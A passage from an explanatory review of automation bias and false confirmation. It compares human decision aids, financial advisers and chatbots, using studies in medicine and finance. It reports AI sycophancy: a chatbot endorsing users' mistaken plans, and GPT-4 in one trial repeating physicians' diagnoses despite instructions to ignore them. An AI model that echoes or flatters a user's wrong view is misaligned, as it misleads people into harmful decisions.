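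People with no medical training are at even greater risk from wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to identify skin conditions. When the tool explained its answers in fluent prose, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% if the AI was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. Someone asking a chatbot about shares, symptoms or a tenancy usually has no expertise in the subject, so the results for inexperienced participants are the better guide to ordinary use.

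The evidence on workload is mixed. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor longer case descriptions increased automation bias, which seems to count against the attention explanation. But the longer cases didn't increase errors among students without software either, so they may not have been hard enough to test it. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants only ten seconds for half of their images. The time limit didn't change how often participants abandoned a correct answer because of the AI, but when they did, their average error was 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without the limit. Participants also moved further towards the AI's estimates when they were short of time.

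A good record can make an aid's rare mistakes harder to catch. Parasuraman and Manzey describe experiments in which people missed more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Dratsch and colleagues relied on a similar effect when they began with ten correct suggestions. Someone who has received dozens of good recipes and spreadsheet formulas from a chatbot may already trust it in the same way when they ask about their savings, even though those successes are little evidence that its financial advice is good.

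Developers often propose explanations as a remedy, but the results conflict. In Pesapane's study, adding heatmaps cut the rate at which radiologists followed wrong recommendations from 36.1% to 17.8% when the recommendation came first. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) found little benefit from heatmaps or from figures on the attributes behind each suggestion. Across 2,760 decisions, the 92 radiologists in that study followed both correct and incorrect suggestions whatever explanation they had. Videos about the strengths or weaknesses of AI also made little difference.

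Two features of Pesapane's design may explain some of the disagreement. The heatmap round always came last, so the radiologists had already used the AI for a round and may have grown warier of it. The researchers also altered the AI's recommendations. If the heatmaps still came from the original output, radiologists could have noticed that they didn't match the altered recommendations. A real AI mistake would not produce this mismatch, because the heatmap would reflect the same mistake.

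Unlike with a heatmap, readers need some knowledge of the subject to test a written explanation. The physicians in the skin experiment could compare the AI's reasoning with what they knew, whereas laypeople had little to compare it with and found wrong answers more convincing. Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the explanation before forming their own view. In Pesapane's study, however, the order made almost no difference, so the benefit of judging first may depend on the task or the kind of advice.

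Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and taught some of them about automation bias. The training reduced commission errors (following wrong instructions) but not omission errors (missing unannounced events). It is easier to remember to question an instruction than to notice that one is missing. Two-person crews made both types of error as often as individuals did.

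In the pathology experiment, participants' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when they had the AI's help. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied somewhat less on the AI, while those who were more confident in their aided estimates relied on it more. These are correlations, so the AI's support may have made people confident, or people may have relied on it most where its estimate already looked right to them.

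### When people reject good advice

Users who ignored their aids completely would make no commission errors, but they would often be worse off. In Skitka's experiment, students would have given about five fewer correct responses in every hundred if they had ignored the aid. In the prescribing experiment, students overrode correct alerts and prescribed the dangerous drug in 8.3% of cases. An intervention that makes people more suspicious of advice may reduce commission errors but lead people to reject correct advice more often.

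Studies of estimates often measure how far people move with the weight of advice. If I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, the weight is

(F − I)/(A − I).

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 20% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it in full). Rosbach and colleagues report that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of the person's own estimate, but that people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Underweighting advice in this way makes people less accurate whenever the adviser is at least as good as they are.

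AI advice may get more weight than that. One study cited by Rosbach and colleagues found an average weight of about 0.54 among general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI, meaning that they moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's. In Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment, the final estimates depended almost as much on the AI as on the experts' first estimates. Yet the experts seemed reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted their initial view, whether or not the suggestion was right.

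Physicians have also gained surprisingly little from a model that outperformed them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, some of them randomly given access to OpenAI's GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial tested neither explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model, but physicians using a better one would still need to know when to believe it.

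A useful experiment therefore has to record how often people accept correct advice as well as how often they reject wrong advice. If people accept both correct and wrong advice ten percentage points less often, they have become more suspicious without becoming better judges of the advice. Whether they are better off depends on how often the aid is wrong and how much harm each type of error does.

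### How far the comparison with sycophancy goes

Some of these findings probably apply to any persuasive adviser. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was credited to an AI or to a human expert. The findings on omission errors are the easiest to apply to chatbots. The saver who hears only about dealing fees is in much the same position as a radiologist whose AI has left a cancer unmarked.

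Commission errors are harder to compare with the effects of sycophantic AI, because in most of these experiments the wrong advice either arrives before the person has formed a view or contradicts the view they have. A sycophantic AI repeats the user's own view. A pilot who follows a false instruction has gauges that showed otherwise, and a pathologist who gives up a correct estimate has noticed that the AI's number is different. The saver whose plan the chatbot praises has no such conflict to notice. Reluctance to accept contradicting advice protected some of the experts, but it does not protect people from an adviser that agrees with them.

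Pesapane's team suggests that radiologists read an image and record their impression before they see the AI's output. This common safeguard preserves an independent second opinion when the software never sees that impression. It could make matters worse with a chatbot if users include their first impression in the question, because the chatbot's answer is then no longer independent.

The usual measures also miss such agreement. A negative consultation requires the person to start with the right answer, so it excludes false confirmation. The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the formula divides by zero. If a chatbot tells the saver that the £20,000 they plan to invest is the right amount, and they become too sure of it to ask anyone else, neither measure records the chatbot's effect.

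## False confirmation: when person and aid are wrong together

False confirmation occurs when a person's initial judgement is wrong and the aid agrees with it, for whatever reason. The chatbot may endorse the saver's bad plan because it tends to endorse whatever users propose, or because the saver never mentioned the two-year deadline.

A person and an aid who both get a yes-or-no question wrong must have given the same answer, but on other questions they can be wrong in different ways. If the saver favours one company's shares and the chatbot recommends another's, and both are wrong, this isn't false confirmation, because the saver at least learns that another answer is possible.

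### The eight possible outcomes

A yes-or-no decision with an aid has eight possible outcomes, because the person's first judgement, the aid's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong. *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025) names three that end in error. In a true conflict error, the person is wrong and rejects the aid's correct advice. In a false conflict error, the person is right at first but accepts the aid's wrong advice. In a false confirmation error, both are wrong and the person keeps their original answer.

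Rosenbacke and two colleagues used these categories to reanalyse an experiment in which clinicians told melanomas from harmless moles. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), who had worked on the experiment, agreed in a published reply that the three errors matter but argued that they are incomplete. They added a fourth error, in which a person abandons a right answer that the aid supports, and the four outcomes in which the person's final answer is right. The table gives their counts for 1,508 diagnoses by 109 clinicians, who judged the lesions first without help and then, in a later round, with an AI that explained its advice.

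| First judgement | Aid | Final decision | Outcome | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | True confirmation, kept | 795 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | True confirmation error | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | False conflict, resisted | 82 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | False conflict error | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | True conflict, corrected | 199 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | True conflict error | 160 |
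| Wrong | Wrong | Right | False confirmation, escaped | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | False confirmation error | 131 |

An error count means little without the number of cases in which the error was possible. Wies and colleagues showed that the weakest clinicians kept their wrong diagnosis in 52 of the 104 cases (50%) where the AI correctly contradicted them, compared with 45% for all clinicians. Rosenbacke's team had claimed that AI helped the weakest clinicians eliminate these true conflict errors.

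In the melanoma experiment, clinicians kept their wrong diagnosis in 131 of the 150 cases of false confirmation, or 87%. Those 131 made up about a third of the 413 final errors. In the other 19 cases, clinicians may have changed their diagnosis without noticing the AI's mistake, because at least two weeks separated the rounds and people often judge a difficult image differently the second time. Clinicians also abandoned 58 correct diagnoses that the AI supported.

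In the study by Wies and colleagues, the AI and the clinicians tended to misjudge the same lesions. The AI was wrong in 29% of the cases that clinicians had got wrong, but in only 15% of those they had got right. If the errors had been unrelated, there would have been about 100 cases of false confirmation instead of 150. The researchers describe the correctness of the two as independent, because the clinicians first judged the lesions without advice, but some lesions are probably hard for everyone. False confirmation can therefore be common even when the AI isn't given the person's view.

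Sycophancy adds to these cases by turning conflict into agreement. In the earlier example, with 700 right users and 300 wrong ones, the sycophantic adviser agrees with 70 more right users than the independent adviser does. These users move from false conflict to true confirmation and avoid some bad advice. The sycophantic adviser also agrees with 135 more wrong users, who move from true conflict to false confirmation and no longer get a correct objection.

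The melanoma results give a rough idea of how much harm this exchange could do. If the 1,000 users in the example responded to each situation as those clinicians did, 239 would end up wrong with the independent adviser, 39 of them through false confirmation. With the sycophantic adviser, those numbers would be 271 and 157. The total rises by only 32 and is still below the 300 who were wrong at the start, but most of the users who end up wrong now have the adviser's support. Real users might learn to discount a sycophantic adviser, which this calculation ignores.

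### Physicians whose errors the AI confirmed

In Rosenbacke's own experiment, 11 physicians in Sweden judged which of ten young children would have recurrent ear infections. The physicians first ranked seven risk factors, such as breastfeeding and daycare attendance, and made a diagnosis for each child. They could revise each diagnosis after seeing an AI's prediction, and again after seeing how much weight the AI gave each factor. This produced 330 diagnoses from only 110 pairs of physician and child. The AI was right about six of the ten children. Rosenbacke told the physicians to assume that the AI had passed validation and met national guidelines.

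In 24 of the 110 first diagnoses, the physician was wrong and the AI agreed. Physicians kept all 24 after seeing the AI's prediction and all but one after seeing the explanation. After seeing only the prediction, they also kept all 35 correct diagnoses that the AI agreed with and changed 15 of the 51 it disagreed with. "I don't change where I'm already correct," one physician said, apparently taking the AI's agreement as proof.

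Rosenbacke reports that false confirmation accounted for about two-thirds of all errors, but the study's counts give lower figures. After physicians saw the AI's prediction, 52 diagnoses were wrong, and 24 of these (46%) were cases of false confirmation. After they saw the explanation, 47 were wrong. Rosenbacke attributes 29 of these (62%) to false confirmation, but in six of the 29 the physician had been right at first and switched to the AI's wrong answer after seeing its prediction. Without those six, the share is 49%.

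Even the corrected share is a poor guide to ordinary practice. The physicians were initially right only half the time, probably because they saw only the risk factors, and the AI was wrong about four children in ten. With error rates that high, the two were bound to be wrong together often. The study also had no group that reviewed the cases a second time without the AI, so some or all of the physicians might have kept their wrong diagnoses anyway. If so, the AI's agreement didn't make those decisions worse. False confirmation causes harm only if the person would otherwise have reconsidered, asked someone else or acted less boldly.

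The explanations could have exposed some of the shared errors. The physicians had already ranked the risk factors themselves, so they could have checked whether the AI had reached the same diagnosis for different reasons. Only one physician went back to cases where the AI had agreed. For the four children the AI misdiagnosed, the physicians' accuracy fell from 45% without the AI to 32% with its prediction and 25% with its explanation, because more of the physicians who had been right changed their answers to match the AI's.

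Some authors have argued that a doctor needs no further check when an AI agrees with the diagnosis. *AI and XAI second opinion*, an article that Rosenbacke co-wrote, counters that this depends on how common false confirmation is. In the melanoma data, the AI agreed with 1,003 first diagnoses, of which 15% were wrong. It disagreed with 505, of which 71% were wrong. If colleagues have time to review only some diagnoses, they should start with the disagreements. But a clinic that reviewed only those would miss 150 of the 509 original errors.

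### Pathologists and advice close to their own

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for false confirmation in the pathology experiment described earlier, in which 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and later with an AI. They counted the AI's estimate as agreeing with the expert's if it was within 15 percentage points of the expert's first one. They found 78 cases in which the two agreed and the first, AI and final estimates were all too high or all too low by more than five points. They compared these with 139 cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were also wrong but the AI's estimate did not agree with the first.

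When the AI's estimate was close to the expert's first estimate, it influenced the final answer more than that first estimate did, with statistical weights of 0.60 and 0.25. When it was distant, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Average confidence was 3.87 out of 5 in the close cases and 3.24 in the distant ones. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts favoured advice that matched their earlier errors.

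How the researchers chose cases weakens this conclusion. A case counted as close only if the final estimate erred in the same direction as the AI's, but distant cases had no such condition. This would make the experts appear to follow close advice more than distant advice even if they treated both alike. It is also hard to separate the influence of the expert's first estimate and the AI's on the final one when the two are close. The difference in confidence may partly reflect the images, since experts may feel surer about images on which they and the AI roughly agree.

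The researchers had predicted that a ten-second limit would strengthen the experts' preference for matching advice, but their main measure of that preference fell from 0.65 to 0.56. The measure is how much the gap between the expert's final estimate and the AI's grows for each extra point of gap between the expert's first estimate and the AI's. An expert who always moved 35% of the way to the AI's estimate would score 0.65, and one who always moved 44% of the way would score 0.56. The fall may therefore mean only that hurried experts moved further towards the AI in general, as the earlier results also suggest. Rosbach and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that automation bias displaced confirmation bias when time was short. The fall doesn't show that hurried people are safer from false confirmation.

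### Why measures of reliance miss the effect

The weight of advice, (F − I)/(A − I), is undefined when the advice A equals the initial estimate I, whatever the final estimate F is.

Rosbach and colleagues used a version that doesn't solve the problem:

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

If the advice equals the initial estimate and the person keeps that estimate, the formula gives 0/0. If the person changes it by any amount, the final estimate is equally far from the initial estimate and the advice, so the result is always 0.5. An expert who ignored the AI and changed their mind for another reason therefore appears to have given its advice half the weight.

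The measure is also unreliable when the advice is close to the person's first estimate. Suppose a pathologist who ignores the AI first estimates 40% and two weeks later, by chance, estimates 45%. If the AI's estimate is 50%, the formula gives a reliance of 0.5. If the AI's estimate is 80%, it gives about 0.13. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, average reliance was 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice. This kind of chance variation could explain such a small difference.

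*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to advice that was very close to or very far from their own opinion. Close advice changed their confidence more than their estimates, so measuring estimates alone may miss part of its effect. The lower weight given to close advice conflicts with Rosbach and colleagues' finding that such advice had more weight, but the effect on confidence agrees with their finding that it went with higher confidence.

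An increase in the saver's confidence may matter more than any change in the estimate. A saver who is 60% sure of the plan may mention it to a friend before investing a small sum, but at 90% the same saver may invest the whole deposit and tell nobody. A study of false confirmation therefore needs to record how sure people are before and after the advice, how much they commit and whether they seek another opinion.

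### Who should give their view first

People who see the AI's answer first may be drawn towards it, but if they state their own view first, a chatbot may repeat it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied how the order affects people. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional judgement, which they could revise after seeing the AI's assessment.

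When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged the case before seeing it. On findings where experts seldom disagree, radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start were more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These differences are small given how few participants there were. For findings that need urgent care, the order made almost no difference to how often radiologists followed a flag.

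Judging first made people reluctant to change their judgements. The eight radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 provisional judgements, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Since the AI was more accurate than the radiologists overall, they probably rejected many useful corrections. Recording a judgement first didn't noticeably lengthen the work.

Fogliato and colleagues also asked when the radiologists would want a colleague's opinion. When the radiologist and the AI both reported a finding, radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start wanted a second opinion in 1% of cases, compared with 3% for those who judged first. When the radiologist reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's output from the start wanted one in 11% of cases, compared with 6% for those who judged first. The numbers are too small to settle the matter, but they are some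 evidence that false confirmation may do harm by discouraging radiologists from consulting a colleague who would have caught the error.

People who see advice first aren't always drawn to it. In the five studies of *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015), people who saw advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended up close to it than when people judged first. The Pesapane mammography study, described earlier, found little difference between seeing advice first and judging first. How strongly people are drawn to advice they see first may depend on the task and on whether they see the advice as a verdict or a starting point.

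With a chatbot, the order in which person and AI answer can also change the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a diagnostic partner. In one group, the AI analysed each written case before the physician answered. In the other, physicians wrote their answers first and pasted them into the chat with the case. In both groups, the AI could then compare its view with the physician's and comment on each diagnosis.

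The researchers had told the AI to disregard the physicians' answers when it formed its own, but it didn't always do so. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them first and in 3% when it had not. Its recommended next steps overlapped completely with the physician's in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively. The researchers made this comparison after the trial and did not report how many of the repeated diagnoses were wrong. Repeating a correct diagnosis does no harm, but the AI's agreement is weaker evidence than if it had reached the diagnosis independently.

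Physicians scored higher with the AI than without it, whether it went first or second. They scored 85% when it went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 75% score without AI came from the first answers of the physicians who later consulted it, so part of their improvement may reflect a second look at the case. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the AI-second group. An AI that has seen a physician's opinion can evidently still give a useful second one. After physicians consulted it, their scores on those questions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

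### Keeping the first view from the AI

To avoid both problems, the person can record a view before seeing the AI's answer, and the AI can answer without seeing that view. The radiologists who judged first in Fogliato and colleagues' study worked this way, as did the physicians and pathologists in the experiments by Rosenbacke and by Rosbach and colleagues. This takes more care with a chatbot, because Everett and colleagues found that telling it to ignore the physician's answer was not enough. The software would have to withhold the physician's answer until the AI had replied.

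Without special software, the saver could write down the plan, the amount and how sure they are. They could then open a new conversation and ask what someone should do with a deposit they want to protect and will need in two years, without naming the company or hinting at a preference. If the chatbot recommends an insured account, the saver has a disagreement to resolve, and the note makes it harder to forget how strongly they believed in the shares. They can still show the chatbot the plan afterwards and ask what is wrong with it.

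This arrangement stops the AI from copying the person's error, but both can still make the same error independently, as the melanoma data show. It also doesn't make people listen to the AI. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study seldom changed a recorded judgement, and the physicians in Rosenbacke's study kept about 70% of the diagnoses that the AI contradicted, whether or not the AI was right.

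### Systems that speak up only to object

A critiquing system, an older kind of decision aid, never tells users they are right if it comments only when it detects a problem. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes critiquing systems as taking a problem and the user's partial or finished solution and returning a critique. They can work with limited knowledge, which suits open-ended fields and users who don't want to hand over the decision.

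Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critiquing system with medical technologists identifying antibodies in four test cases. Those with the system made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than a control group without it. The prescribing software described earlier works similarly, issuing an alert only when a prescription looks dangerous. Compared with working without it, students missed far fewer dangers when the software worked, but more when it failed to warn them.

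An AI system can mislead people as badly by staying silent about a bad plan as by praising it. Users who expect the system to object to bad plans will take its silence as approval, so it falsely confirms the plan without explicitly agreeing. The risk grows with the system's reliability, because users have more reason to trust its silence.

A chatbot could act as a critic if it were instructed to list only the faults in a plan. It would never praise the saver, but the saver's enthusiasm in the plan could still influence which faults it mentioned. A program that applies fixed rules doesn't have this weakness, though it can check only what its designers anticipated. A chatbot critic could at least list what it had checked. If the list covered dealing fees and the company's profits but not the date when the saver needs the money, the saver might notice the gap.

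## Financial advisers who support what the client already wants

A financial adviser usually sees the client's portfolio before recommending anything, so the advice is rarely an independent second opinion. The harm from agreeing with a client's mistake is also easier to measure in finance, because the losses are sums of money. Researchers studied human advisers who go along with their clients' mistakes long before people began asking chatbots about shares.

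### Advisers who agree when it pays

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to meet financial advisers and present different portfolios as their own. Some portfolios had a fault that benefited the advisers financially, such as return chasing (buying whatever has risen recently). Others went against the advisers' interests because they held company stock or consisted of index funds, which track a whole market for a very low fee.

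The advisers encouraged return chasing. They also pushed actively managed funds, whose managers pick the investments and charge more for it, even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio of index funds. An adviser who only wanted to please the client, or only wanted to correct mistakes, would have left that portfolio alone.

On those two kinds of portfolio, the advisers tended to support the mistaken clients and oppose the sensible ones, so a client who knew this should have become less confident in their choice after hearing approval. The pattern may not hold for every plan. An adviser who earns commission on funds has a financial reason to talk the saver out of putting the deposit into one company's shares, but no financial reason to suggest an insured account instead.

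### Advisers who make the same mistakes themselves

Advisers can also sincerely believe in the bad advice they give. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared the personal investments of Canadian advisers with those of their clients. A summary of a 2017 version of the paper, CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor’s Personal Investing Performance?*, gives the sample as 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two large firms between 1999 and 2013. The advisers typically invested their own money as they advised their clients to. They traded often, chased returns, preferred expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little.

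The advisers' net returns were −3% a year, similar to their clients'. Before fees, the advisers earned 0.68% a year less than their risks would normally have earned, and the clients earned 0.14% more, so fees probably explain most of the loss. If the saver has £25,000, losing 3% a year comes to about £1,480 over two years. The advisers kept investing this way after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to convince.

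A client who asked one of these advisers "would you put your own money in this?" would often have heard an honest yes. The question can expose a conflict of interest, but not a mistaken belief that the adviser shares. *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier draft by the same researchers, found both problems in Canada. Advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests, but differences in their beliefs explained most of the variation in what they earned from clients.

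Advisers and clients may resemble each other partly because clients choose advisers who think as they do. Advisers also don't always make clients' habits worse. Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases*, used data from a large Swiss retail bank and found that advisers reduced some of their clients' biases but hurt the performance of clients' share trades. The reduction in biases didn't make up for the worse performance.

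### Free advice that few investors followed

*Good Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2011) studies what happens when the adviser has nothing to gain. In 2009, a large German brokerage offered free advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers, first by email and then by phone if they didn't reply. A computer program produced the recommendations, and the brokerage took no commission on them. *Impact of Free, Unbiased Investing Advice* (LeCompte) gives the exact number as 8,195 and the period as May 2009 to March 2010.

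Only about 5% of the investors, roughly 400 people, accepted the offer of advice. They tended to be older, wealthier and more financially sophisticated than those who declined. *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012), the published version of the study, reports that the investors who most needed the advice were the least likely to obtain it. Most of those who accepted then ignored the recommendations completely. More than a third acted against them, buying securities the program hadn't recommended and selling ones it had told them to keep.

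The program's recommendations differed sharply from what these investors already owned. German shares made up 52% of their portfolios, and the recommendations would have cut that to 31%. Following the advice in full meant replacing 75% of the average portfolio, but these investors had already been replacing about 70% of their holdings every year, so effort alone probably doesn't explain why they ignored it.

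People can therefore be very unlikely to follow sound advice when it contradicts what they are doing. But the brokerage's customers hadn't asked for advice, unlike people who consult a chatbot. The study also had no group whose advice supported their existing portfolios, so it can't show whether people would have followed agreeable advice more often. Even that comparison would have been hard to interpret, because clients told to carry on can follow the advice without changing anything. A control group given no advice would be needed to show how many would have carried on anyway.

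### Three causes of bad agreement

An adviser may endorse a bad plan because the endorsement earns them money, because they believe the plan is good, or because they fear the client will leave if they object. The client sees the same endorsement in each case, but the remedies differ. An adviser who sincerely believes in a bad plan will still endorse it after commissions are banned. Better training could correct that mistake, but it won't help when the adviser already knows the plan is bad.

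The audit study gives good evidence that advisers' pay affects their advice, and the Canadian data give good evidence that their beliefs do too. None of these studies measured advisers' fear of losing clients. The German experiment makes that fear look reasonable, since few clients may listen to an adviser who contradicts them. Prendergast's theory of "yes men", described earlier, shows how a similar pressure can arise between workers and their superiors.

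A language model earns no commission, so a chatbot has an equivalent of an adviser's pay incentive only if the company that runs it profits from what users buy, for example through advertising or its own financial products. An auditor could test whether such profits affect the advice by repeating the audit study with a chatbot and checking whether it objects less to faults that make the company money than to equally serious faults that don't.

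A financial adviser can support what a client wants because they share the same mistaken belief, and something similar can happen with AI models. A model learns from text that people wrote, and if that text is full of enthusiasm for certain shares, the model may recommend them to everyone. This is an ordinary error rather than sycophancy, but it falsely confirms the view of any user who already shares that enthusiasm.

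The model's developer, unlike the model itself, has clients to lose. Training on users' approval can therefore push the model towards agreement, much as the fear of losing business pushes an adviser. The strength of this commercial pressure is unclear, because participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful. Of the three causes, only this pressure to agree depends on the user revealing what they want to hear, so asking a neutral question can help with it, but not with a model that is itself mistaken about risk.

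### What language models recommend

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann tested for investment biases that models pick up from their training data in *Biased echoes* (2025). They told ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini that an investor aged 15, 30 or 50 had $10,000 to invest and was willing to take few, some or many risks. They asked for a table of investments with names, ticker symbols and amounts. They ran each of the 27 combinations of age, risk and model ten times, for 270 prompts in their basic design.

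They scored the resulting portfolios on five risks: the share invested in the United States, concentration in particular industries, the share in heavily traded investments, the share in actively managed ones, and fees. They measured industry concentration by adding up the squares of each industry's share, so a portfolio in one industry scores 1 and a portfolio spread equally over ten scores 0.1. Across four studies, the models' advice increased all five risks, and instructions meant to remove the biases only partly worked.

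Some of these measures are debatable. American companies make up more than half the value of the world's stock markets, so even a global index fund invests heavily in the United States. The researchers also counted bonds and money market investments as actively managed, so quite cautious advice could raise the score for that risk. The models are now several generations old. The prompts gave the investor's age and appetite for risk but didn't mention any investment the investor already favoured. The results therefore concern errors that models may share with users, and can't show how the models respond to a plan like the saver's.

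Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues reached a more favourable result in *AI Financial Advice* (2026), using newer models and questions from ordinary people. They asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to an AI and request advice on spending and investing, and kept the 952 responses that passed their checks. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 until death, by age 90 at the latest. For each year of a simulated person's life, they took a question from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, substituted the simulated person's figures, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second model turned the written advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew random changes in income, employment and asset prices before moving on to the next year.

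The researchers compared the results with people's reported behaviour and with a life-cycle model, which calculates how much someone should spend, save and invest in risky assets over a lifetime when income and returns are uncertain. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and more than a fifth in every age group had less than $10,000. Nearly everyone who followed the AI's advice each year owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by age 30. By retirement, about 35% also held some individual shares, but these averaged 2–3% of their wealth. The main results were similar with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.6 Terra.

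Only 6% of respondents mentioned cash for emergencies or anything similar, but 84% of the answers did, so these models don't simply repeat what people tell them. In MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), Choukhmane called the quality of the advice surprising, because developers don't design these systems to improve financial decisions and the answers might have encouraged bad habits or flattered the user.

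The advice also had weaknesses. After a job loss, the AI recommended cutting spending by about half, roughly in line with the fall in income, even though the simulated people had savings to draw on. It also tended to say where new savings should go without telling people to adjust what they already owned. If the saver had already bought the company's shares, such an answer could direct next month's savings sensibly but leave the main danger, the existing shares, in place. A saver who took the answer as a full review would then make an omission error.

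The AI's advice also changed with what people wrote in their questions. When questions mentioned inflation or a possible recession, the AI recommended saving about four percentage points more of income and holding about two points less in shares. Advice based on men's questions led to nearly $60,000 (about 4%) more wealth at age 60 than advice based on women's, mainly because the AI recommended more shares in response to men's questions. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended share funds came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third remained when the researchers sent identical questions labelled "I am a man" or "I am a woman".

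For individual shares and riskier assets such as cryptocurrency, the difference came entirely from what people wrote, and men were more likely to use words like "crypto". An AI that recommends more crypto to someone who mentions it may be respecting a preference or going along with a mistake, and the simulation can't show which. It also doesn't test sycophancy directly, because respondents asked how to divide savings between shares and safer options, and fewer than 3% named a specific investment. A model that gives them good advice might still praise a saver's plan to buy one company's shares.

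### From advice to real trades

Choukhmane and colleagues stress that they estimated the effect of following the advice, not the effect of receiving it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an AI's advice people adopt. In spring 2024, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw one of two fixed AI recommendations, aggressive or conservative, and could change their choices.

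About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. About 81% of participants made changes, and those who did moved about halfway to the recommendation. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect. The aggressive advice led people to take more risk, with no detectable change in expected return per unit of risk. The recommendations ignored what participants had first chosen, so the experiment shows how far people follow advice in general, and they may respond differently to advice that agrees with them.

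There is less evidence on decisions involving real money. Choi and colleagues describe a 2026 field experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which savings bank customers received AI-based advice before a series of investment decisions. They also cite a 2026 study by Bianchi and Brière, who found that automated advice in employee savings plans made investors pay more attention and trade more. Both studies concern systems built for investing. No study yet seems to have followed investors' real trades after a general chatbot endorsed a plan they already had. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of people with and without a chatbot includes investment tasks, but these are experimental decisions.

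Privacy is part of the reason for the gap. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) explains that research with brokerage records raises privacy and regulatory concerns, so its 80 volunteers traded with virtual money instead. People may take more risk with it than with a house deposit.

### What one endorsement can cost

Suppose two savers each have £25,000 and ask a chatbot whether a certain company's shares are a good buy. It gives them identical, approving answers. One invests £200, the other invests £20,000, and the share price then halves. The first saver loses £100 and the second loses £10,000, a difference that comparing the answers would not reveal.

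The saver loses W × s × d, where W is their wealth, s is the share of it they commit and d is the fraction by which the price falls. In the table, W is £25,000, d is 0.5 and the house requires a deposit of £22,000.

| Share of savings committed | Amount invested | Loss | Savings left | Enough for the deposit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | £200 | £100 | £24,900 | Yes |
| 10% | £2,500 | £1,250 | £23,750 | Yes |
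| 40% | £10,000 | £5,000 | £20,000 | No |
| 80% | £20,000 | £10,000 | £15,000 | No |

The harm can grow faster than the amount lost. If the investment halves in value, the saver can still buy the house only if they committed £6,000 or less. Even without such a cut-off, each pound usually matters more to someone who has fewer left. Economists often model this by measuring wellbeing as the logarithm of wealth, and on that scale losing £10,000 of the £25,000 is about 127 times as bad as losing £100.

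Not all of the loss is the chatbot's doing. If the saver would have committed a share s₀ without advice and commits s₁ after it, the part that the answer caused is

W × (s₁ − s₀) × d.

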